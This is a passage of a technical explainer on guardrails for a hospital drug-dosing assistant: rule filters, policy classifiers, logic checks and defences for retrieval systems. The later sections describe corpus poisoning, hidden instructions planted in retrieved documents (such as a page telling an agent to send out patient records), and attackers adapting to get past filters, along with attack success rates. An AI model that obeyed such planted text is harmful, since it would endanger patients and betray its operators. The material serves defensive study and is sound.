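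The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If 90 of every 100 questions are about ordinary doses and 10 are about kidney disease, the software could meet a 90% target by getting 95% of the first group right and only 45% of the second. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets too, so with 99 cases, the true success rate for any one set can easily be three percentage points above or below 90%.

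All of this assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. More exactly, it assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to have come in any order. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee failed when the new questions came from a different distribution, and also when the researchers added misleading material. In a hospital, a new edition of the handbook, an updated model or a children's ward starting to use the assistant could have the same effect. The threshold would stay the same and the software would keep returning answers, so the hospital could detect the failure only by having people label a sample of recent answers. It also needs a separate set of labelled cases for any group of patients, such as those with kidney disease, that it wants a separate guarantee for.

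## Rule-based filters and programmable guardrails

The checkers in the previous section need a source to compare an answer with, but many of a hospital's rules don't depend on whether a source supports the answer. For example, the hospital may want anyone who reports an overdose to get the poison line's number, whatever the model would have written. Developers enforce such rules with guardrails, which run outside the model.

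The table lists the main kinds of rule, roughly from the least to the most expressive.

| Kind of rule | Example | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Word or pattern match | Block replies that contain a staff phone number | Code |
| Validator on a field | The dose must be a number no higher than 40 | Code |
| Dialogue flow | A report of an overdose gets a fixed reply | Code, after a language model has labelled the message |
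| Validator chain | Check the format, the dose and the tone, and ask again on failure | Code, sometimes with classifiers |
| Policy classifier | "Don't help staff to medicate themselves" | A language model |
| Logic check | A limit that depends on kidney disease, age and other drugs | A solver, after language models have translated the text |

A rule-based filter is deterministic, so it always gives the same text the same verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

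### A rule for doses

Suppose the hospital's software has already looked up whether the patient has kidney disease. A simple rule in Python could then block any dose of fictamol above the handbook maximum:

```
limit = 20 if kidney_disease else 40
for number in re.findall(r"(\d+(?:\.\d+)?)\s*mg", reply):
    if float(number) > limit:
        block(reply)
```

The pattern matches a number followed by "mg", and the code blocks the reply if any such number exceeds the limit. The table shows the results for a patient with kidney disease, whose limit is 20 mg a day.

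| Reply | Number found | Actual daily dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40 mg a day" | 40 | 40 mg | Blocked |
| "0.04 g a day" | None | 40 mg | Released |
| "two 20 mg tablets twice a day" | 20 | 80 mg | Released |
| "1,000 mg a day" | 000, or zero | 1,000 mg | Released |
| "20 mg a day, not the usual 40 mg" | 20 and 40 | 20 mg | Blocked |

To catch the three dangerous replies that got through, the code has to convert every dose to the same unit and work out the daily total:

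$$D=n\times s\times c\times k$$

Here $n$ is the number of tablets taken at a time, $s$ is the strength of each, $c$ converts the unit to milligrams (1,000 for grams) and $k$ is the number of times a day. "Two 20 mg tablets twice a day" gives 2 × 20 × 1 × 2, or 80 mg a day.

Finding the four numbers in free text is harder than multiplying them. "One or two tablets as needed", for example, has no fixed total. It is safer to have the model fill in four separate fields, which a constrained decoder can enforce, and to have code calculate the total and write the sentence the nurse reads. If the model wrote that sentence, it could contradict the fields. Even then, the rule sets only a maximum, so it would allow a dose of 4 mg for a patient who needs 40 mg.

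### Dialogue flows

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, runs between the user and the model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe its rule language, Colang, which mixes plain English with Python. A rule for overdoses might look like this:

```
define user report overdose
  "My patient took four fictamol tablets by mistake"
  "She's had 80 mg today, what do I do?"

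define bot give poison line
  "Call the poison line on extension 5050."

define flow overdose
  user report overdose
  bot give poison line
```

A canonical form is a short label for the meaning of a message, such as "report overdose". When a nurse writes a message, the software finds the developer's most similar examples and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes a label for the message. If the label matches a flow, code takes the next step from that flow. Otherwise, the model generates the next step.

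If the model labels the message correctly, the nurse reliably gets the poison line's number. But the label is a prediction and can be wrong. If a nurse writes "I doubled her evening tablets by accident" and the model labels it as an ordinary question about doses, the overdose flow never starts. Rebedea and colleagues found that each label needs at least three examples to work well. Some models also varied the wording of their labels so much that the software had to accept similar labels as well as exact matches.

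The toolkit can also use a language model to check whether a message is a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model break its rules) and whether a reply is harmful. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two checks together raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to nearly 99%, but also blocked 2% of helpful ones. Running the three steps of a dialogue flow one after another roughly tripled the cost and delay of a reply. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) adds that the toolkit had no control over the cost of a request.

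### Validator chains

Guardrails AI, another open-source toolkit, runs a series of checks on a model's output. *Position* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on guardrail design, explains that the developer specifies the structure and types of the output in an XML format called RAIL. The software turns this specification into a guard and wraps it around the model. Code can check the format, and the developer can add classifiers for properties like toxicity. If a check fails, the software can send the model a corrective prompt and check the new output.

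Retrying helps when the model has made a slip, such as leaving out a field. It is riskier when the check itself makes mistakes, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass. Suppose a model keeps giving a wrong dose and a classifier misses 20% of wrong doses. With one attempt, 20% of these answers reach the nurse. With up to three attempts, and if the misses are independent, the share is

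$$1-0.8^3\approx49\%$$

A code validator has a similar weakness. If the corrective prompt says that "40 mg" is above the limit, the model may well write "0.04 g" next, which is the same dose but passes the simple dose rule.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Some rules are too vague to write as code. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify conversations by category of harm, and developers can supply their own categories. Its first version was built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Dong and colleagues point out that its reliability isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how well the model interprets the categories.

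OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger, 120-billion-parameter version labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once, against 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. A text counts as correct only if every label is right, so if there were five policies, an accuracy of about 86% on each would produce the same figure. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better.

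A policy classifier should change its verdict when the policy changes. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by deleting from the policy only the rule that a text broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, switched only 36% of the time. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules.

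A classifier like DynaGuard may therefore keep enforcing a rule after the hospital withdraws it. Li and colleagues offer their own model as a solution. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents one of the newer classifiers, reports an accuracy of 89.3% on one test of user-written policies and 71.8% on another. A hospital can run the deletion test on any of these models with its own rules.

### Policies as logic

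A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses one in a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models first turn a document into formal rules, which people can review. The rules for fictamol might be:

```
(=> kidneyDisease (= maxDoseMg 20))
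(=> (not kidneyDisease) (= maxDoseMg 40))
```

The arrow means "if … then". When the assistant answers a question, language models translate the question into premises and the answer into claims. The solver then tests each claim against the rules and the premises. A claim is valid if it can't be false, invalid if it can't be true, and "satisfiable" if it could be either.

| Question | Answer | Translation | Result |
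|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in kidney disease? | 20 mg | kidneyDisease = true, maxDoseMg = 20 | Valid |
| Limit in kidney disease? | 40 mg | kidneyDisease = true, maxDoseMg = 40 | Invalid |
| Limit? | 40 mg | maxDoseMg = 40 | Satisfiable |

A check for sufficient context would probably miss the case in the last row. The solver finds that 40 mg is right for some patients and wrong for others, so the software can then ask the nurse about kidney disease.

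### Why translation is the weak step

The solver's reasoning is sound, but it applies to the translation, which AWS warns may contain errors. For example, the handbook might say "20 mg in kidney disease, unless a specialist advises more". If the model drops the exception when it writes the rules, the solver will correctly prove that a specialist's 30 mg dose breaks the translated rule, even though the handbook allows it.

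Even people who build tests for translating English into formal logic find it hard to decide which translation is correct. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates English into a logic for sequences of events. Its developers found ambiguities and inconsistencies in the existing tests and removed 48% of the data. The system then scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets. On real driving laws, the main obstacle was a gap between the legal vocabulary and that of the formal rules.

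The models can also make errors when they translate the answer. If a nurse writes that a patient is "on dialysis", they must translate this as kidney disease. If they leave the premise out, the solver returns "satisfiable" instead of "invalid", which at least prompts a question. If they wrongly set kidneyDisease to false, the solver returns "valid" for 40 mg. AWS has several models translate the same text and measures how often they agree, but this doesn't catch mistakes they all make.

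AWS also advises against policies that require the models to compute a value during translation. The hospital should therefore have ordinary code calculate the total for "two 20 mg tablets twice a day" before the check.

The published accuracy figures come from the developer. AWS's release notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives an accuracy of "up to 99%" at detecting correct responses. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that soundness exceeded 99% on their benchmarks, meaning the service very rarely approved an invalid statement. A system can achieve this partly by giving no verdict on ambiguous text, so a hospital would also need to know how many of its own answers get a definite verdict.

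*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, defends the approach by arguing that a solver remains sound when a language model does the translation, whereas a language model acting as judge offers only probable correctness. It cites a system that solved 95% of the competition mathematics problems in miniF2F, with the Lean proof checker certifying every step. But those problems are already written in formal language, so only the proofs need checking, whereas a hospital's problems must first be translated, and the translation determines what the solver proves.

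AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists other limits. The service supports only US English, and it reports problems without blocking anything, so the hospital's own software has to act on the result. In June 2026, AWS added a tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This should fix mistakes that the tests cover, but a missing exception would remain if nobody had written a test for it.

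### One request from start to finish

A working system combines several of these rules. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places to apply them in the current version of NeMo Guardrails: the user's input, retrieved passages, the course of the dialogue, calls to other software, and the output. Suppose a nurse writes, "Anna Berg is on dialysis. What's the most fictamol she can have?"

1. **Input rule.** Code looks up Anna Berg's record and stores the fact that she has kidney disease. It then replaces her name with a placeholder, so that the model never receives it. A classifier checks the message for a jailbreak and finds none.
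2. **Retrieval rule.** The search returns this year's fictamol entry and last year's. Code compares the edition dates and discards the old entry.
3. **Generation.** The model reads the current entry but replies "0.04 g a day".
4. **Output rule.** Code converts the dose to 40 mg a day, compares it with her limit of 20 mg and fails the reply.
5. **Action on failure.** The software withholds the reply, shows the nurse the handbook's entry on fictamol with the kidney limit highlighted, and records the failure for a pharmacist to review.

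The order of the rules matters. If the software removed the name before looking up the record, it couldn't find the patient, and the output rule might use the usual limit of 40 mg and let the reply pass.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when a rule can't run, for example because the computer hosting a classifier doesn't respond. The software should withhold replies about doses, but it can be more lenient with questions about visiting hours.

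Developers can test some of these stages separately. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an interface that checks retrieved text or other content without generating a reply.

### Misses and false alarms

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on rules from 17 AI laws and policy documents in 13 language settings, such as Arabic, Turkish and Canadian French. Some requests broke a rule openly, while others hid the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The table shows the percentage of violations that each classifier missed and the percentage of simple safe requests that it wrongly flagged.

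| Classifier | Missed: simple requests | Missed: disguised requests | Missed: model replies | False alarms: simple requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66 | 97 | 95 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70 | 84 | 97 | 4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56 | 96 | 97 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6 | 28 | 56 | 27 |

The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because it received the relevant rule with each text. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their general categories of harm, which don't cover everything in national regulations and probably don't cover a hospital's own rules either. The high miss rates are therefore still a reason not to use these classifiers without adapting them. The labels are also uncertain, because they came from five language models and human annotators agreed with them 82% of the time.

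A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged about 45% of harmful texts and about 45% of safe ones, so it was close to guessing. But its F1 score on disguised requests was 0.47, compared with 0.27 for Llama Guard 4, so a hospital choosing between them by F1 alone would have picked the 1-billion-parameter model.

False alarm rates depend heavily on the test. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 27% of the simple safe requests in BabelSafe, but almost none of the disguised ones. In *Exstill* (2026), a chip developer's November report, gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models wrongly flagged 18% to 29% of the items in another test, while the developer's own classifier wrongly flagged 10%. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a classifier for Taiwan, reports, based on field use, that false alarms can substantially harm users' experience and raise maintenance costs.

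Training a filter for its specific task can reduce both false alarms and missed violations. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares three filters on 607 items, 238 of them harmless. A general model without special training wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless items and missed 15% of the violations. A conventional classifier wrongly flagged 6% and missed 4%, while COGNIT-Guard wrongly flagged one item and missed 2%. The test items resembled the system's intended use. With so few harmless items, its actual false alarm rate could still plausibly be 2%.

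### Delay and languages

All three filters in that comparison took less than a tenth of a second on average, so a simple classifier adds little to the time a nurse waits. Classifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding are much slower. Li and colleagues found that their own model, which skips most of that reasoning, was about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. OpenAI handles the delay partly by using small, fast classifiers to decide which content its large classifier should examine.

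Guardrail coverage varies by language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma 27B appears to have flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a classifier can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flag harmless text. HaloGuard's developers added training data to prevent this.

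OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on general knowledge questions in 14 languages, and the larger version scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that these scores don't directly measure how well the model applies a policy. Code-based filters can also fail in some languages. The dose pattern searches for "mg", so it would miss the Russian abbreviation "мг".

### The case for systematic design

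Dong and colleagues argue that developers should build guardrails the way engineers build safety-critical software for cars and aircraft, by writing precise requirements, designing the whole system to meet them, and testing and verifying the result. In their view, toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI provide a language for writing rules but no method for deciding which rules are needed or checking whether they work together.

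Dong and colleagues' main concern is that the toolkits apply each rule independently, leaving it unclear what should happen when two rules conflict. For example, a general filter might block the phrase "lethal dose" when a hospital's policy requires the assistant to warn about lethal doses. Dong and colleagues propose resolving such conflicts in advance with methods from logic and decision theory. They would have experts from several fields set the requirements, and would use learned models for common cases and explicit rules for rare ones, where there is little data to learn from.

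*Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* (Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) argues that in specialist fields, general guardrails may not check whether information is up to date or deal with conflicting findings. A drug handbook needs guardrails that do both.

Dong and colleagues argue for systematic design but do not test it against ordinary practice. They also concede that requirements such as fairness and the absence of toxicity are hard to define precisely, which makes their engineering process hard to apply in those cases. The process suits a dose limit much better, because a pharmacist can state the limit exactly and a tester can list the ways of writing a dose. Gaps in the open tools, which a later section covers, add to the work.

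### Objections to many layers

The usual alternative to careful design is to add more filters, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose five filters each miss 30% of bad replies and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and the software blocks a reply if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, then

$$\text{bad replies missed}=0.3^5\approx0.2\%$$

$$\text{good replies blocked}=1-0.95^5\approx23\%$$

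Stacking filters causes many false alarms, and its benefit depends on the filters failing independently, which is unlikely. Filters that search for "mg" will all miss "0.04 g", however many there are. Classifiers built on similar models or trained on similar data probably also miss many of the same replies. If 10% of bad replies escape all five filters for a common reason, the stack misses at least 10%, even if the formula gives a lower figure.

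Requiring two filters to agree before blocking a reply reduces the share of bad replies caught. If a fast classifier passes only suspicious replies to a slower one, and each catches 90% of the bad replies it examines, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This arrangement saves time and reduces false alarms, but the slower classifier can't catch bad replies that the faster one misses.

Layering filters can still be worthwhile when they check different things. Rebedea and colleagues found that checking both the request and the reply was much more robust than checking either alone. For doses, the hospital could combine a validator that calculates the daily total with a comparison against the handbook entry, because an unusual unit or an outdated edition is unlikely to make both checks fail in the same way. It would then have to test all the filters together with realistic questions, since testing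 each one separately would not reveal errors that they all miss or mistakes in the order of the rules.

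## When the sources are false or hostile

If the drug handbook is wrong, a grounded answer repeats its errors. Citations and checkers offer little protection, because they show only whether the source supports the answer.

### Errors, planted documents and hidden instructions

| Problem | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A misprint gives 400 mg instead of 40 mg | Review before publication |
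| Outdated page | Last year's entry gives 60 mg | Edition dates and version records |
| Corpus poisoning | Someone plants a forged entry that gives 400 mg | Control over who can add documents |
| Hidden instructions | A leaflet contains text telling the assistant to recommend a certain brand | Separating instructions from data |

Honest errors can mislead a system without any attacker. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, mention that Google's AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the average F1 score of answers fell from 0.55 to 0.44 as the share of retrieved passages replaced with random ones rose from 10% to 30%. That decline was gradual, but random passages mostly just leave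 out the answer, while an error such as a misprinted dose is more dangerous because it looks like an answer.

Corpus poisoning means planting false or harmful documents where a retriever will find them. A poisoned document has to rank highly for the target question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack that many researchers use as a standard test, plants five documents per question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 97% on Natural Questions. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% for the same poisoned documents with a different retriever and different models, in a corpus of 2.68 million passages. A large corpus therefore gives little protection when the model reads only the top few results. Other attacks need only one document, and some aim to make the system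 refuse to answer.

Hidden instructions work because a model receives the developer's instructions and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, so it may obey a command that appears in a document. This is called indirect prompt injection. The danger is greater if the model can take actions, such as sending email. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) warn in a second survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, that an agent may also store malicious text in its memory, where it can affect later tasks.

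### Control over the collection

The most direct defence against planted documents is to limit who can add or change documents. The hospital could let only its pharmacists edit the handbook and require a second pharmacist to approve each change. The second approval would also catch some honest errors. It wouldn't stop a dishonest pharmacist with a willing colleague, and an assistant that searches the open web can't use this defence.

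Researchers have published little about this stage. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting content, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus on protecting the collection or tracing bad content in it. These counts don't measure how well the defences work. Access control is also ordinary computer security, so RAG researchers may have less to write about.

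Provenance records show where each passage came from, who approved it and which edition it belongs to. If the publisher signs each entry cryptographically, software can reject any entry that someone altered afterwards. Version records let the hospital restore an earlier entry and find the answers that relied on the bad one. But a valid signature proves only who published the text, so an entry containing a pharmacist's misprint would still pass the signature check.

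Tools such as ContextCite can help trace a wrong answer to the passages that caused it, but Tran and colleagues point out that they mostly diagnose failures rather than prevent them. The tools can also become less accurate when an attacker rewords the false text or when good and bad passages both contribute to the answer.

### Weighting sources by reliability

A system that has to use sources of mixed quality can give the better ones more influence. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, treat a document's position in web search results as a sign of reliability, since search engines have long worked to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. Their software draws 20 random pairs from the top 50 documents, has the model answer from each pair, and looks for answers that agree. Each document is 10% less likely to enter a pair than the one ranked just above it. The top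 document therefore has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one pair, compared with 2% for the bottom one.

They tested this on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini and one document containing hidden instructions. Accuracy was 68.6% both without an attack and with the hostile document ranked last, but fell to 60.8% when it was ranked first. The method therefore gives less protection against attackers who can reach the top of the rankings. Xiang and colleagues don't use rank as evidence of reliability because attackers can manipulate it.

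A hospital can decide for itself how much weight each source gets, for example by always ranking its own handbook above a manufacturer's leaflet. The ranking from its internal search would be a poor substitute because it measures only relevance.

### Separating instructions from data

A developer can mark retrieved text as data in the prompt and tell the model not to obey commands in it, but the model may still obey them. Detectors can check the text for commands, or check the model's activations for signs that it has drifted from its task, but they can miss some attacks.

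A stricter design keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. In Cordon-MAS, described by Mohanty and colleagues, one model turns the documents into structured claims, another checks the claims against each other, and a third writes the answer from the verified claims alone. This takes three or four model calls in sequence.

Suppose each claim about fictamol has only three fields, for the drug, the condition and the dose, and a constrained decoder allows only a number in the dose field. That field can't carry a hidden command, but it can still carry a false dose. The model that extracts the claims still reads the hostile text, so it should have no access to email or patient records.

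### Fixing the plan before reading

A similar separation can protect agents that take actions. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a list of steps, which ordinary code carries out. A different model reads the documents but can only return values for the steps that need them.

Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to email the maximum dose of fictamol to the children's ward. The plan is to search the handbook, extract a number and send it to the ward's address. If a retrieved page contains a command to send patient records to someone else, the command has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the page can't send email. However, a false dose on the page would still reach the ward.

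This design doesn't suit every task. If the nurse asks the assistant to follow a new protocol, the planner can't list the steps before the protocol is read. The planner must also choose from a trusted list of tools. Tran and colleagues describe an attack in which false tool descriptions lead an agent to pick a tool that the attacker controls.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, the system from Xiang and colleagues, limits the influence of each passage instead of trying to recognize bad ones. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and software combines the answers.

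Suppose a nurse asks for the usual maximum dose of fictamol, and the search returns ten passages from different websites. Seven lead to the answer 40 mg, two to 60 mg and one to 20 mg, so 40 mg wins. In the worst case, an attacker replaces passages that supported 40 mg with ones that support 60 mg.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 40 mg | Votes for 60 mg | Votes for 20 mg | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
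| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 40 mg |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 40 mg |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 40 mg |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 60 mg |

If the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, then $c$ corrupted passages can't change the result as long as

$$a-c>b+c,\quad\text{or}\quad a-b>2c$$

Here the lead is five votes, enough to withstand one or two corrupted passages but not three. The result is certified, meaning it holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, even hidden instructions, since each passage has only one vote.

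Simple voting requires answers that match exactly. For free text, RobustRAG can extract the keywords from each passage's answer, discard those that appear in too few answers, and have the model write a final answer from the rest. Each answer counts a keyword only once, so one corrupted passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one. To certify a result, software works out which keywords an attacker could add or remove, generates the answer for every combination, and takes the worst one. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. No passage can add more than one to a token's total, so corrupted passages can't overturn a large enough lead.

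The table shows results for Mistral 7B with ten passages, at most one of them corrupted. Each test had 100 questions. The short-answer figures are for the keyword version.

| Test | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% |

Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly under any attack within the limit. Real attacks may do less damage. When one passage contained hidden instructions, RobustRAG answered 72% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 5% for ordinary RAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

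### Limits of the vote

The certificate holds only if the attacker controls few of the retrieved passages. PoisonedRAG plants five documents per question, so if all five reach the top ten, they make up half the votes. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy fell to zero at that point. The certificate also does not protect against honest errors. If seven websites copied the same misprint, it would win the vote by a wide margin.

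Voting also needs several independent sources. A hospital handbook may have only one entry for fictamol, and if that entry is forged, there are no others to outvote it. The method therefore suits web search better than a closed collection, where the hospital can control who writes the entries.

Some answers require combining several passages. Suppose one passage gives a drug's usual limit as 40 mg and another says that kidney disease halves it. Neither passage alone leads to 20 mg, so a vote may well return 40 mg for a patient with kidney disease. Even if one passage states the 20 mg limit, passages that give only the usual limit could outvote it.

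RobustRAG can put passages into groups and take one answer from each group. If ten passages are split into three groups of three with one left over, two particular passages have only a 20% chance of being in the same group, assuming their positions are random. This split also produces only four votes, so two corrupted passages could force a tie even if all the groups would otherwise have agreed. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and voting on each, but they didn't test this.

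### Successors to RobustRAG

ReliabilityRAG also has a version that starts with a separate answer from each passage. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the passages in that set together, which preserves details that would be lost in keywords. In tests with Llama 3.2 3B, short biographies scored 73 out of 100 with this method and 56 with RobustRAG.

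The proof by Shen and colleagues assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted and that the contradiction test rarely makes mistakes. It also applies only when the number of passages is large enough, so it gives no definite guarantee for ten passages. The contradiction test can be unreliable in practice. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that their version of this defence wrongly rejected 42% of clean documents across four collections.

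*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages in small sets, turns each set into a vector, and looks for the set closest to the majority. The method requires more than half of all possible sets to contain no corrupted passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so two corrupted passages leave enough clean pairs (28), but three do not (21). If the ten passages are combined in sets of three instead, two corrupted passages are too many.

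Tan and colleagues guarantee only a limit on how far the final vector can move, so the answer can still be wrong. This guarantee may be too weak for doses, because passages that differ only in "40 mg" and "60 mg" could have very similar vectors. The argument that the result stays close to the clean passages also depends on clean and poisoned vectors being far enough apart. The method targets false text, not hidden instructions.

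### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 works up to April 2026 and found that researchers had tested few defences against such attackers. They name RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions. RAGShield compares numerical claims across sources and over time. RobustRAG has the stronger evidence because its proof covers every attacker who stays within the limit it assumes.

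Tran and colleagues classify defences by where they act rather than by how well they withstand adaptive attackers. Many of the defences in both surveys are filters that look for unusual wording, odd similarities between passages or abnormal activity inside the model. Xu and colleagues warn that such filters struggle to spot newer poisoned documents, which are fluent and resemble the rest of the collection. *RAGSentinel* (2026) adds that a defence based only on the surface of the text relies on something the attacker controls.

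Later tests support this concern. TriShieldRAG screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved passages by trust, and compares answers from three different models. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then presented the poisoned documents differently but kept the same false claims, and all 500 passed the entry screening. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full system and 56% with no defence.

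The other layers failed together because all three models read the same poisoned passages. In one case, agreement between the models reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost every time. Using models from different companies doesn't avoid this problem, but RobustRAG does by keeping the passages separate.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and found that at least 13 used poisoned documents with a recognizable feature, such as an unusual length. A real attacker could leave such features out. When the researchers removed one such feature from existing poisoned documents, the retriever still found 93% of them, and the share that got past a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%. Once the attacker adapted, 98% of poisoned documents also got past the researchers' own filter.

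| Defence | Result against fixed attacks | Evidence about adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | At most 15% of attacks succeeded | Proof, if few enough passages are corrupted |
| ReliabilityRAG | Usually more accurate than RobustRAG | Proof for large numbers of passages, if the contradiction test is reliable |
| PRA-RAG | As few as 1% of attacks succeeded | Proof about the vector, not the answer |
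| TriShieldRAG | 1% of attacks succeeded | 62% succeeded |
| RAGuard filter | Missed 19% of poisoned documents | Missed 76% after removal of one feature |

*RAGuard* (2026), which describes a different system with the same name, leaves tests against established attacks such as PoisonedRAG to future work. Access control and fixed plans don't depend on recognizing hostile text, so rewording an attack doesn't defeat them. They are more likely to fail because of stolen passwords or software bugs.

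A defence can also cause harm that a low attack success rate doesn't show. Of the 21 evaluations, 12 didn't report how often the defence rejected clean documents at the threshold it used. In the hospital, a rejected document could be the one with the kidney limit. Dahal and Xiong found in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where the undefended system hadn't given it. They recommend running the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, with and without the defence, so that developers can count the failures it prevents and the ones it adds.

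## How retrieved documents affect refusal of harmful requests

Retrieved documents can weaken a model's safety even if they are accurate and nobody has tampered with them. Several studies have found that a model that refuses harmful requests may not keep doing so when it reads harmless documents. Refusing here means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, not abstaining because the sources lack the answer. For example, a hospital's assistant should refuse to help someone poison a patient, whatever its handbook contains about overdoses.

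### A safe model with safe passages

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the top five passages from a BM25 search of Wikipedia. A policy classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16.

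Only 5.3% of the searches returned a passage with a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from six of the models.

| Model | No passages | Only safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
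| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came after searches that returned only safe passages, mainly because nearly 95% of searches did so. Retrieving an unsafe passage still made an unsafe answer four times as likely. The rise in unsafe answers from 0.3% without retrieval to 7.9% with only safe passages is better evidence that safe passages can cause harm. Some of these passages may have been mislabelled, though, because An and colleagues counted a passage as unsafe only if two models both flagged it.

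Researchers read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe passages and found two explanations. In some cases, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage on how to counter climate change denial into material for a misleading speech. In others, it added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the passages. A groundedness checker might catch the added details, because the passages don't support them, but it could easily pass the misused information.

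An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers direct questions but not requests to summarize sources, so models never learn to refuse when doing the kind of task a RAG system gives them. A single passage changed some models' behaviour, and more passages tended to increase the risk. But adding passages also defeated most of the prompts that the researchers had optimized to jailbreak Llama 3 8B without passages.

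### Four kinds of context

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves, whereas An and colleagues had no control over what each search returned. They tested five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions, each written from a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. Each model answered every question four times: with no documents, with the article that contains the answer, with related articles that don't, and with random articles on harmless subjects. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flagged it.

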